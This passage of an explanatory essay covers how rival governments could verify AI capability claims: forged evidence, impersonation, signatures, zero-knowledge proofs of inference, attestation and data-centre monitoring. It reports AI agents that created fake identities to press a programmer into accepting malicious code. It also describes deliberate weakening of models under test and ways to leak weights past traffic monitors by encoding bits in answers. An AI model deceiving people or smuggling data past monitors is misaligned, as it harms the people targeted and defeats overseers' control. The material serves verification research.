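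American interrogators could not question Curveball until a year after the invasion. The foreign intelligence service handling him denied them access, claiming that he refused to speak to Americans. The Defense Department's human intelligence service, which circulated his reports, considered itself only a "conduit" and left the analysts to decide whether to believe him. They could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had seen what he described.

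Contractors confirmed that a factory built to Curveball's description would work. This showed that he understood the equipment, as you would expect of a chemical engineer, but not that Iraq had built any. The estimate called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his reports were technically plausible. The WMD Commission points out that an ordinary reader would have taken the word as a judgement of his honesty.

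There were several warnings before the war:

- In May 2000, a Defense Department employee working with the CIA met Curveball and thought he had a hangover. He also spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said that he spoke none.
- In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route that his mobile factories supposedly used.
- In April 2002, another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of his information.
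- In autumn 2002, a representative of the service that was handling him told a CIA division chief that he might be inventing his story. The representative added that the service would deny saying this in public.

Analysts explained the wall by suggesting that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. Suppose they thought Curveball was 80% likely to be honest, and that an honest witness had a 10% chance of describing a route with a wall across it, while a liar had a 50% chance. The image should then have lowered their confidence in him to 44%. But if they thought Iraq would build a false wall in half of all cases where the story was true, the wall would be equally likely whether he was honest or lying, and the image should not have changed their confidence. Analysts who are always ready to assume deception in this way can explain away almost any evidence against a forgery.

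Three other sources seemed to support Curveball, but each had supplied only one report on mobile factories. One was a known fabricator. The Defense Department had warned about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts started using it again two months later. Another took back his story after the war. Before Powell's speech, a CIA official argued that much of the remaining support showed only that Curveball had been to certain places, not that he knew of any weapons work there. A weapons analyst disagreed, and her view prevailed.

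Who heard the warnings is still in dispute. The division chief said he had told the CIA's director, George Tenet, and its deputy director, John McLaughlin, about the problem. Neither remembered this, and both said they would never have let doubtful information into the speech. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some doubts, but found no evidence that anyone told Powell about them.

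Investigators found that Curveball's account was false once they could talk to people in Iraq. He had said that his office began the secret programme in 1995, but his supervisors said they had fired him that year. The programme's supposed designers did not know him. He also claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records placed him outside the country at the time. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew all his reports.

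The CIA thought that Curveball had lied to gain permanent asylum, and found no evidence that any organisation had directed him. If the CIA was right about him and the FBI was right about the Niger documents, both frauds were the work of private individuals with little money. A government could have corrected the documents' obvious mistakes and prepared a witness more carefully. But both stories also matched roughly what American analysts already expected. Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme before 1991, and the analysts did not want to be fooled again.

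### What a forged AI record would contain

An equivalent forgery about AI might reveal that a rival's laboratory has secretly trained a system far ahead of anything it sells. A sentence in a memo would not be enough for a technical audience. The forger would probably have to offer at least one of these:

| Forged record | What it might contain | What an expert could check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test results | Scores on difficult tasks, with the model's answers | Whether the answers deserve the scores, and whether a known model could have written them |
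| Training logs | Hourly measurements, crashes and restarts | Whether the chips, time and size of the model are consistent |
| A defector's account | Names, dates and descriptions of methods | When the person worked there, and whether colleagues remember them |
| A recording of the laboratory's head | A familiar voice discussing the project | Where the speaker was that day, and who else heard the conversation |

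Some of these checks need only arithmetic. Suppose a leaked log describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens in 60 days with 10,000 H100 chips. At six operations per parameter for each token, the training would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Running at peak speed throughout, the chips could perform only about 1.03 × 10^26 in that time. They would have had to run at 117% of capacity, so the figures in the log cannot all be true. A forger who knows the formula could avoid the mistake by claiming 30,000 chips, but might still be caught if the rival knows how many chips the laboratory owns.

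Genuine records also have a history that is difficult to invent. Iraq did try to buy the aluminium tubes, and said they were for rockets. American analysts who thought the tubes were for enriching uranium asked why ordinary rockets needed such precise measurements. Iraq gave the IAEA design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. These records showed that engineers had taken the original measurements from a few imported rockets before 1987, and that committees had changed the specifications each time they tried to revive the struggling project. The inspectors checked this against interviews and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

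A real AI project should leave a trail of failed experiments, arguments about money and explanations for changes that later turned out to be mistakes. A forger has to invent reasons for all of this and keep them consistent. An expert can test the documents by asking for one that was not included, such as the minutes of the meeting where the laboratory decided to restart a failed training run. A genuine leaker may not have it, so failure to produce it is only weak evidence of forgery. If a new document explains details in the earlier ones that nobody had asked about, it strengthens the case that they are all genuine.

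Curveball's case suggests how to judge an AI defector. He had worked at the office he described, and his lie was partly about what happened there after he left. A researcher who left a laboratory in 2024 could likewise describe its buildings, staff and methods accurately, then invent a breakthrough in 2026. Correct answers about the buildings would make the invented story seem more reliable. A questioner would learn more by focusing on the period after the researcher left and on the people who would have had to take part in the breakthrough.

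A defector from an AI company may be easier to check than one from Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Researchers publish papers with their colleagues and move between companies, so an intelligence service can often find someone who knows whether the defector worked on a project. This helps much less if the supposed project is inside a closed military laboratory. The service may then have to decide, as the Americans did with Curveball, how much to believe someone whose former colleagues it cannot reach.

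### What generative AI adds to a forgery

Generative AI could have fixed many of the mistakes in the Niger documents. It can correct spelling, match dates to weekdays, and check that an official has the same title on every page. It can also write thousands of emails from dozens of invented employees and give each a recognisable style. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents that the institute was testing in July 2026 created several fake identities to press a real programmer into accepting malicious code, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

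But without an example, AI cannot tell a forger what Niger's real letterhead looked like that year. It also cannot name the engineer on duty when a secret cluster of chips failed. It can only make a reasonable guess, and a rival with a source inside the laboratory may know the answer. If each guess has an even chance of being right, the chance of getting ten right is about one in 1,000.

A larger forgery also gives the audience more to check. Suppose an expert can verify 100 facts in a collection of documents, and the forger has a 99% chance of getting each one right. The chance of making no mistakes is only 37%, compared with 82% if there were 20 facts. Genuine documents contain errors too, so one mistake doesn't prove forgery. Experts have to ask whether someone writing a genuine document would have made that mistake. A tired engineer might easily write the wrong date, but is unlikely to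 forget the name of their own department.

A government can forge documents with less guesswork by starting with real ones that its spies have stolen from the rival. It might change only the results of one experiment and leave thousands of other pages alone, so the letterheads, names and dates would all be correct. AI would be especially useful here, because changing one result may mean changing every email, chart and budget request that refers to it. An expert might be unable to find the alteration without a separate copy of the originals or evidence of what the laboratory did next.

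The people best able to check such a forgery usually work at the accused laboratory. They have the originals, but outsiders may not trust them, and publishing the originals could reveal secrets. A framed laboratory might therefore have to choose between showing its rival how its models work and leaving the accusation unrefuted.

### Impersonating a leader

A forger can imitate the voice or face of a president or chief executive without any internal records, because there are hours of public footage to copy. Sustaining the deception is harder, and success depends mainly on who receives it.

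If a fake video is released publicly, the leader it imitates will soon hear about it and can deny it on television. The video is useful only if it does its damage before the denial, for example by panicking soldiers or investors. A false announcement that a country has built a superintelligent system would be poorly suited to this, because rival governments would want more evidence before changing their policies, and they would hear the denial while looking for it.

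Someone who impersonates a minister in a private call to a foreign minister can avoid an immediate denial, because the real minister does not know about the call. But the impersonator has to answer questions during the call. Generated video can reproduce the minister's face and voice, but the impersonator still has to know things like what the two ministers agreed at their last meeting. Text and recorded voice messages give the impersonator more time to prepare each answer, but they also give the recipient more time to ask someone else.

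An impersonator can write to many people and hope that one is careless. If each of 20 officials has a 95% chance of checking before replying, there is a 64% chance that at least one will reply without checking. One such reply may be enough for a spy who only wants a piece of information. But the method is a bad way to establish a false belief about AI capabilities, because some of the others will almost certainly discover the impersonation and warn their colleagues.

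A faked call from an allied leader could be more dangerous than the planted document in the earlier example, because it can leave a frightened government no time to check. The caller might claim that a rival's secret project will be complete within hours. Such a call would work best if it added urgency to a fear the recipient already had, because the voice alone provides no technical proof.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

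Guilty people can also exploit the public's knowledge of deepfakes by claiming that genuine evidence is false. Researchers call the benefit they gain the liar's dividend. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then saw different responses that the politician might have given, some of which falsely dismissed the story as misinformation.

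These false claims increased support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal. They worked better than apologising or saying nothing. But they had little effect when participants had seen video of the politician's words or actions. The politicians' responses were hypothetical, and the results show how American voters react to scandals rather than how intelligence analysts judge a rival. Video may also lose some of its advantage as people learn how convincing fakes have become.

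A government could also dismiss a genuine recording as fake if it revealed that the government was hiding an advanced AI system. Foreign analysts should give such a denial almost no weight. If the government would deny a genuine recording 90% of the time and a fake one 99% of the time, a denial is only 1.1 times as likely when the recording is fake as when it is genuine. A travel record that places the speaker in another city would be much more useful, provided that the government could not easily have forged it.

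An audience that expects lies may dismiss a government's true denial. When Iraq correctly said that its aluminium tubes were for rockets, one American intelligence centre called this "a poorly disguised cover story", according to the WMD Commission. Some analysts treated Iraq's explanation as further evidence that the tubes were for nuclear weapons. The documents and interviews that Iraq gave the inspectors were better evidence than its denial because they could have contradicted it.

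### Signatures, call-backs and official channels

A leader's office can make impersonation harder by digitally signing its recordings. This works in three steps:

1. The office creates two linked keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. For each recording, its software calculates a digest, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. It signs the digest with the secret key.
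3. The recipient's software calculates the digest again and uses the published key to check the signature.

If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed exactly that file. To attribute the file to the office, the recipient also needs to know that the published key belongs to the office and that nobody has stolen the secret one. The signature does not show that the statement is true, or even that the leader spoke. The office can sign an artificial video of its own leader as easily as a real one. Cameras that sign their own recordings have a similar weakness, since somebody can point one at a screen playing a fake video.

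Digital signatures protect the public from forgery by outsiders better than they protect a rival government from deception by the government that signs. A ministry that wanted to exaggerate its AI capabilities would sign the false announcement. If the claim later became embarrassing, the ministry could say that someone had stolen its signing key. That excuse would be more believable if the ministry had reported the theft before anyone questioned the announcement.

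The more consistently the office signs its recordings, the more strongly a missing signature suggests forgery. If the office signs 99% of its genuine recordings, a recording forged without the key is 100 times as likely to be unsigned as a genuine one. If it signs only half, the forgery is only twice as likely to be unsigned. News organisations also crop and compress videos, which invalidates the signature, as editing does with AI text. People would therefore often see genuine statements without a valid signature, and would need a convenient way to find the original.

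A simpler defence against a suspicious call is a call-back, in which the recipient hangs up and calls the supposed speaker on a number they already had. A number taken from the call itself could lead back to the forger. To fake the speaker's confirmation, an impersonator would also have to take over the known line. Asking about something only the two of them know gives further protection, though a spy who has listened to their earlier calls may know the answer.

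Call-backs fail most often for practical reasons. A junior official may hesitate to hang up on someone who sounds like a foreign minister, and the real minister may be asleep or on a plane. Governments can avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance that every unusual request needs confirmation through an embassy or a dedicated line. Officials can then check a request without accusing the caller of anything. A forger can still insist that the matter is too urgent to wait for confirmation, but under such a rule that is a reason for suspicion.

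| Check | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | Someone with the key signed this exact file | Who used the key, and whether the statement is true |
| Call-back to a known number | Someone on the expected line confirms the message | Whether an intruder controls the line |
| Confirmation through an embassy | The other government stands by the message | Whether that government is lying |
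| Direct interview with a source | The source can answer new questions | Whether the source really saw the events |

A rival could use these checks to confirm that a claim about a secret AI project came from the country's leader, but not to find out whether the leader was bluffing. If the claim turned out to be false, the rival would know whom to hold responsible. A government that has confirmed a claim through its own embassy can no longer blame an impersonator, so it faces a larger penalty for lying than one whose claim reached its rival through an anonymous recording.

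## Proving a capability without handing over the model

A rival that has confirmed that a claim about an AI system is official still has to find out whether the claim is true. The government making the claim (the prover) could hand over a copy of the weights, but the rival (the verifier) would then have the system too. If the prover offered access through an API, the verifier could train its own model on the answers. A supervised test gives away much less. The prover keeps its weights secret, while the verifier sets the problems and looks for cheating.

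### A test that a rival could accept

Suppose the prover claims that its model can solve at least 70% of a certain kind of engineering problem. The two governments could check this in five steps:

1. The prover commits to a model by calculating a digest of the weights and giving it to the verifier. The prover then cannot retrain the model after seeing the problems without changing the digest. But the committed file may already contain stolen answers.
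2. The verifier writes 10,000 new problems, and the two sides draw 100 of them at random. Each side seals a secret number in an envelope, and the two numbers together determine the draw, so neither side can control it. The prover therefore cannot rehearse a few favourite tasks. Its spies may have stolen some of the problems, though. If they have 1,000 of the 10,000, about ten will appear in the test, and a model that can really solve 40% will score about 46%.
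3. The model answers on an isolated machine, with a fixed number of chips and a deadline. It cannot pass questions to another developer's model over the internet, and the deadline limits what hidden experts could do. The prover may still have loaded a different model from the one it committed to.
4. Both sides record every question, instruction and answer, along with any random numbers the model used. The prover cannot later leave out failures, but the record doesn't show what produced the answers.
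5. The two sides load the committed weights onto a second machine that they both trust, check the digest, and repeat some of the answers. If 20 of the 100 answers came from somewhere else, repeating ten at random would expose at least one of them 90% of the time. If only five did, the chance would be 42%. A perfect match would still leave open whether the prover stole the model.

The fifth step is the hardest to arrange because the prover has to put its most valuable file into a machine that its rival helped choose. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a state helping to build verification tools could hide a backdoor in them and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

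The genuine model may also give a different answer when it is run again on the same prompt. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. One different word early in an answer can change everything after it. *TOPLOC* keeps a compact record of the model's intermediate calculations, which a checker compares with a new run. In its experiments, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. *DiFR* (2025) also allows for these differences when checking a repeated run. Both methods require the checker to have the weights, so the two governments would still need the trusted machine.

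### What 80 correct answers out of 100 show

Suppose the model solves 80 of the 100 problems. Another draw from the same pool would probably give a slightly different score, so the verifier should treat 80% as an estimate. If p is the share solved and n the number of problems, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range of plausible success rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

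Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95% interval, which means that the formula would capture the true rate in about 95% of such tests. More problems make the interval narrower:

| Problems solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 of 25 | 61% to 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

A score of 80 is good evidence for the prover's claim, because a model that solved exactly 70% of such problems would get 80 or more right less than 2% of the time. But if a government tested that model privately 20 times, it would have a 28% chance of getting at least one such score, and it could publish only that score. The verifier therefore has to know about every attempt.

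The interval applies only to problems like those in the pool. If 80 of the 100 were easy and 20 were hard, a model that solved all the easy ones and none of the hard ones would also score 80%. Its interval for hard problems alone would be 0% to 16%. A verifier who cares about hard problems needs to test them separately.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Cryptographers have developed a way to do the fifth step without showing anyone the weights. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. Your friend hides the balls, decides whether to swap them, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. If you can see the colours, you will always answer correctly, whereas someone bluffing has a one in 1,024 chance of guessing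 right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers, your friend is convinced but hasn't learned which ball is which colour.

For an AI model, the prover claims that the weights with a given digest produce a given answer to a given question. Running the model involves billions of multiplications and additions, which the prover's software turns into equations that must all hold. The verifier can check them without repeating all the work.

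Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed result C = A × B, a verifier can choose a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes about three million multiplications. An incorrect C passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 tests with fresh lists is at most about one in a million. Proof systems for AI use more elaborate versions of this idea, and the zero-knowledge ones also mask the numbers so that the checks don't reveal the model's weights.

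The prover can even calculate the random numbers without the verifier's help, from a digest of its earlier messages. It cannot predict the digest, so it cannot prepare a false result to suit the tests. The finished proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

### From toy models to 400 billion parameters

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They proved that a model had produced each answer, then combined the proofs into a certificate that a model with a given digest had achieved a given score. Each proof took 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with 19,800 parameters and 142 seconds for part of an image generator with about a million parameters. Their language model, nanoGPT, had only 250,000 parameters but did more arithmetic, so each proof took 46 minutes. It also required holding a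 219-gigabyte file, the proving key, in memory. Anyone could check the finished proof in under three seconds.

South and colleagues reported time and memory rather than prices, but a full test would have been prohibitively expensive. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token needed its own proof, so proving 100 answers of 500 tokens each would have taken one machine about 4.4 years.

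Proofs have since become much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes that Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT* proved a run of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in about 22 seconds. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which it uses for each token. The reported times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of text, so they are only roughly comparable:

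| System | Model | Parameters | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 13 minutes for one pass through the model | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

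FlashProve could prove 100 answers in about 16 minutes on one H100 chip if each question and its answer fit into 1,024 tokens. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), each proof is a file of about 19 megabytes that takes about 17 seconds to check. Committing to the weights takes about another 39 minutes, once per model. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, which would be far too much for every customer's question but trivial for a diplomatic test.

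Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, but they reveal some information about the model. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak secret weights and recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

Most of these figures come from the systems' own developers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran the public version of zkLLM and estimated that a proof for a 32-layer model would take about 25 minutes. That is nearly twice the published time for the 13-billion-parameter model, though the hardware and settings were different. It also found that published systems generally needed between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token.

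### What a valid proof can leave out

It is easier to prove that a model produced a short text than to prove that it did work that would alarm a rival. Anthropic tested FlashProve on 1,024 tokens at a time, and Sable took 398 seconds to prove 16,384 tokens. For work that takes hours of computing, such as OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026, governments would still need the trusted machine.

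A proof may also cover less of an answer than it seems to. Solberg, who built a competing system, points out that FlashProve normally proves only one token, the model's first choice to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token in the answer but applies a looser standard. Sable proves the whole answer, including any random choices and the decision to stop.

Some newer systems save time by proving only a random sample of the calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the proving time for a seven-billion-parameter model from 388 seconds with zkLLM to a few milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested sampling on a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run.

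*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a sampling system that works with the model a company actually serves and keeps its weights hidden. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song designed these settings to catch companies that substitute a cheaper model, but they would be much too lenient for a capability test, in which a hidden expert might need to supply only one sentence. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much proving work, and one sentence might still go unnoticed.

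The prover could also cheat if the proof conceals the instructions that accompany each question. Experts could solve the problem, put the solution in the instructions and have the model repeat it. The proof would still be valid because the model would have produced the answer. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the prover to reveal all the instructions or commit to them before the draw. Song's system includes standing instructions in the commitment.

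South and colleagues suggest that a provider could answer first and prove later, so that slow proofs don't delay the service. They acknowledge that a late proof shows only that the committed model can produce the answer, and that the provider may have used something else at the time. This matters to a customer who paid for a particular model, but it matters little to a rival that wants to know what the model can do, as long as the prover fixed the instructions in advance.

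FlashProve and Sable both prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem but changes some of its answers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers tested 192 ordinary replies, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A company could therefore struggle to prove that its model produced the answers it normally gives customers. In a capability test, the prover can use the whole-number version throughout. If that version solves 80 problems, the prover has a system that can solve them, whatever its ordinary model would have done.

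Even a perfect proof of a score cannot make up for a bad test. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, and the model would pass every cryptographic check even if it were poor at everything else. A proof also cannot show that the answers stayed secret until the prover committed to the weights, or that the test measured what the prover says it did.

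### Whom secure hardware requires you to trust

Attestation can identify a model with less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. When a machine loads a model, a secure chip signs a digest of the software and the weights, using a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the digest with the prover's commitment. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents such hardware as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

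The verifier has to trust the manufacturer to keep its keys safe and to have designed the chip well. Song adds that the verifier relies on the chip's built-in software and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as power use. Researchers have broken secure chips before, and a government that owns the machine has more time and opportunity to tamper with it than a remote hacker.

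Rival states would find it especially hard to trust each other's chip manufacturers. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe a signature from an American chip if the American government could demand the manufacturer's keys, and American officials would have the same doubts about Huawei chips. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because each side can write its own program to check it. Writing that program still takes care, because Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's published protocol, formal proofs and working code agree exactly.

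The verifier could instead supply the machine, and the prover would keep it in its own building and never return it. The machine might contain a backdoor that hides pieces of the weights in its signatures, but 100 signatures with 512 hidden bits each would leak only 6.4 kilobytes. A 400-gigabyte model is more than 60 million times as large. The prover would still have to make sure that the machine had no other way to communicate, such as a concealed radio.

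### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors face a similar problem when a country offers to dismantle a nuclear warhead. They need to know that the warhead is real, but the country cannot let them see its design. One solution is a sealed instrument that compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead and shows only a green light for a match or a red light for a mismatch. The inspectors could pick the reference at random from missiles on duty, since a country that relies on a missile for deterrence is unlikely to arm it with a fake.

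The inspectors have reason to fear that the instrument will always indicate a pass, and the inspected country has reason to fear that it will secretly record the design. Rivals that expected each other to cheat have agreed on such equipment before. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft may carry only agreed sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country can inspect the aircraft before the flight or provide its own. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, in the Joint Verification Experiment.

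Weights are easier to identify than warheads. Two genuine warheads of the same type differ slightly, so the instrument has to allow for some variation, whereas a digest of the weights must match exactly. Just as an inspector could choose a warhead from a missile on duty, a verifier could test the model behind a popular public service instead of one the prover has prepared specially.

The comparison with warheads fails once the inspection is over. A warhead can be in only one place, so inspectors can seal it, count it and watch the country take it apart. A country that lets inspectors watch it delete an AI model may still have other copies. It may also retrain the model the next day, and a test of the old weights is then little evidence of what the country can do. Even a small change to the weights gives the new version a completely different digest, so an inspector who finds that version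 cannot tell from the digest that it is related to the old one.

### Why success proves more than failure

If the model solves 80 fresh problems under supervision, the prover has a system that can solve problems of that kind. This supports a lower-bound claim that the prover can do at least this much, even if the prover has a better system elsewhere or the model could have done better with more time.

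Suppose instead that the prover wants to show that its AI is weak, and the model solves none of the 100 problems. The Wilson interval for its success rate is 0% to about 4%, and 10,000 failures in a row would reduce the upper end to about 0.04%. But these figures apply only to that model with those instructions, tools and time limits. No number of failures can prove a limit on what any of a country's models can do, because the testers may not have brought out the tested model's full ability, and the prover may have deliberately weakened it or withheld a better one.

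Even honest testers can miss a great deal. With the wrong harness and settings, they would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a dangerous system. If the country has one and wants to show it, it passes a supervised test 90% of the time, while a country without one passes 2% of the time. A pass is then 45 times as likely to come from a country with the system, and raises the verifier's estimate to about 98%. Now suppose the country wants to look weak. If it has the system, it fails 90% of the time by submitting a different system for the test, and if it doesn't, it always fails. A failure lowers the estimate only to about 47%.

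Cryptography doesn't remove this asymmetry. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the committed model failed all 100 problems, but not that the prover had no other model. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verification, which mainly strengthens existing claims, from evaluation, which looks for new information about a system. A claim of weakness is partly about systems the prover hasn't mentioned, so the verifier would have to look beyond the test, for example at the country's data centres.

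### Possession and authorship

A government that passes the test has shown that it possesses a capable model, but it may have stolen the weights. A thief and the developer could commit to the same file, answer the same problems and produce equally valid proofs. If both submitted unaltered copies, the matching digests would show that at least one had not made the model independently, but the thief could avoid this by changing a single weight.

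Publishing a digest of the weights as soon as training ends would help the real developer. If the weights later turned up in another country, the developer could show the file to a trusted examiner as evidence that it had them first. But the digest establishes only who published first, and a quick thief could publish one before the developer did.

A stronger proof of authorship would cover the training itself. The developer would commit to the training data, the initial weights and a series of intermediate versions, then prove that each version followed from the one before. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could also support rules based on training compute, which currently depend on developers' own reports.

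The amount of computing required is a serious obstacle. The lower of FlashProve's ratios for running a model is 72. If proving each step of training also cost 72 times as much as performing it, a proof for DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run would cost about $400 million. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proposes a zero-knowledge proof of training, reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. At the slower rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens, so a verifier could check only a small sample of a large training run. A thief who had also stolen the training data and the model's intermediate versions might still be able to answer those checks.

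## Inspections, audits and the handling of accusations

A supervised test provides evidence about only one model on one day, so two rival governments that want lasting confidence in each other's claims need repeated inspections.

In a standing regime, each country first declares its data centres, chips and large training runs, so inspectors can compare what they find with specific claims. Instruments keep recording between visits, and inspectors can question the people who do the work. The two sides also agree in advance on the penalty for lying, so that neither is trying to excuse a particular lie when they set it.

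Repeated inspections can make a fake more likely to be exposed. In the earlier example, a government gained from faking only if its chance of exposure stayed below 20%. If each monthly inspection has a 10% chance of exposing the fake, the cumulative chance passes 20% in the third month and reaches 98% after three years. These figures assume that the inspections are independent. If the same trick fools the inspectors every time, further visits don't raise the chance of exposure, so inspectors have to vary their methods.

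### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the inspectors' job into four subgoals. Two concern the work that a country declares, and two concern work that it doesn't:

- confirm that the country produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says
- confirm that those models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as a test score below a limit
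- confirm that known data centres are not doing any other work
- confirm that the country has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips

The paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could contribute to these subgoals:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Security functions inside each chip log what it does | Rivals may not trust the chip's supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
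| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and a secure cluster reruns declared work to see whether it accounts for the total | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
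| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country's own agencies look for violations | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

According to the paper, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses. If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 94% of the time. But whistleblowing and interviews rely on the same employees, so a government that frightens them into silence defeats both layers.

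The three hardware layers are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that cheats could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers still need ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, for example, and to recognise data that a cheat has prepared to survive a partial rerun. They also need server enclosures that reveal tampering. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, so an agreement that took effect soon would depend heavily on what people say, evidence of the kind that misled American agencies about Iraq.

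The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to keep inspectors out of smaller ones. DeepSeek's stated figures for V3 imply 2,048 chips running for about 57 days, which is close to the bottom of that range. An inspection regime with these limits might therefore miss a future model that needs surprisingly little computing.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

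A country that secretly trains a model in a monitored data centre eventually has to get the model or its answers out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would record everything entering and leaving a data centre without showing the contents to the other side. It would work in five steps:

1. The operator routes every connection with the outside world through the device. Inspectors make sure that there is no other way out.
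2. The device overwrites parts of each data packet's address label that could carry a hidden message. It uses random numbers that both sides help to generate. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can send a code through their timing.
3. It calculates a digest of the contents and sends only the digest to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal, so the operator can see that nothing else is leaking out.
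4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some digests at random. The operator takes the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and compares it with what the operator declared.

The operator cannot rewrite its history, because the verifier already holds the digests. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. Random checks are much less effective when false records are rare. With ten false records among a billion, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 0.003% chance of finding one, and ten messages might be enough to carry the answer to an important problem.

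Neither side has to trust a processor the other built, which avoids the disputes over American and Chinese chips that make attestation difficult. The passive splitters let each side watch the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it.

The main remaining leak is through the model's answers. A model can often phrase an answer in several ways, and an operator could choose between them to encode a secret message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way even if inspectors rerun the work. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Software that makes a model produce exactly the same output when rerun would prevent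 most of this leakage. An operator who faked hardware failures as a code could send only about a kilobit a day.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus parts, which would cost less than the engineers. Even a perfect version would not help with data centres that inspectors don't know about, or with an employee who walks out with a storage drive.

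### Four levels of audit

Private companies build many of the strongest models, so a government regime would probably draw on company audits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four assurance levels according to how much an auditor can see and how much deception could survive the audit:

| Level | Typical access | Deception that could survive | Readiness (January 2026 estimate) |
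|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of API access and some private documents | Any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
| 2, moderate | Months of access to some model internals, records and staff | Undisclosed training runs, secret systems and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
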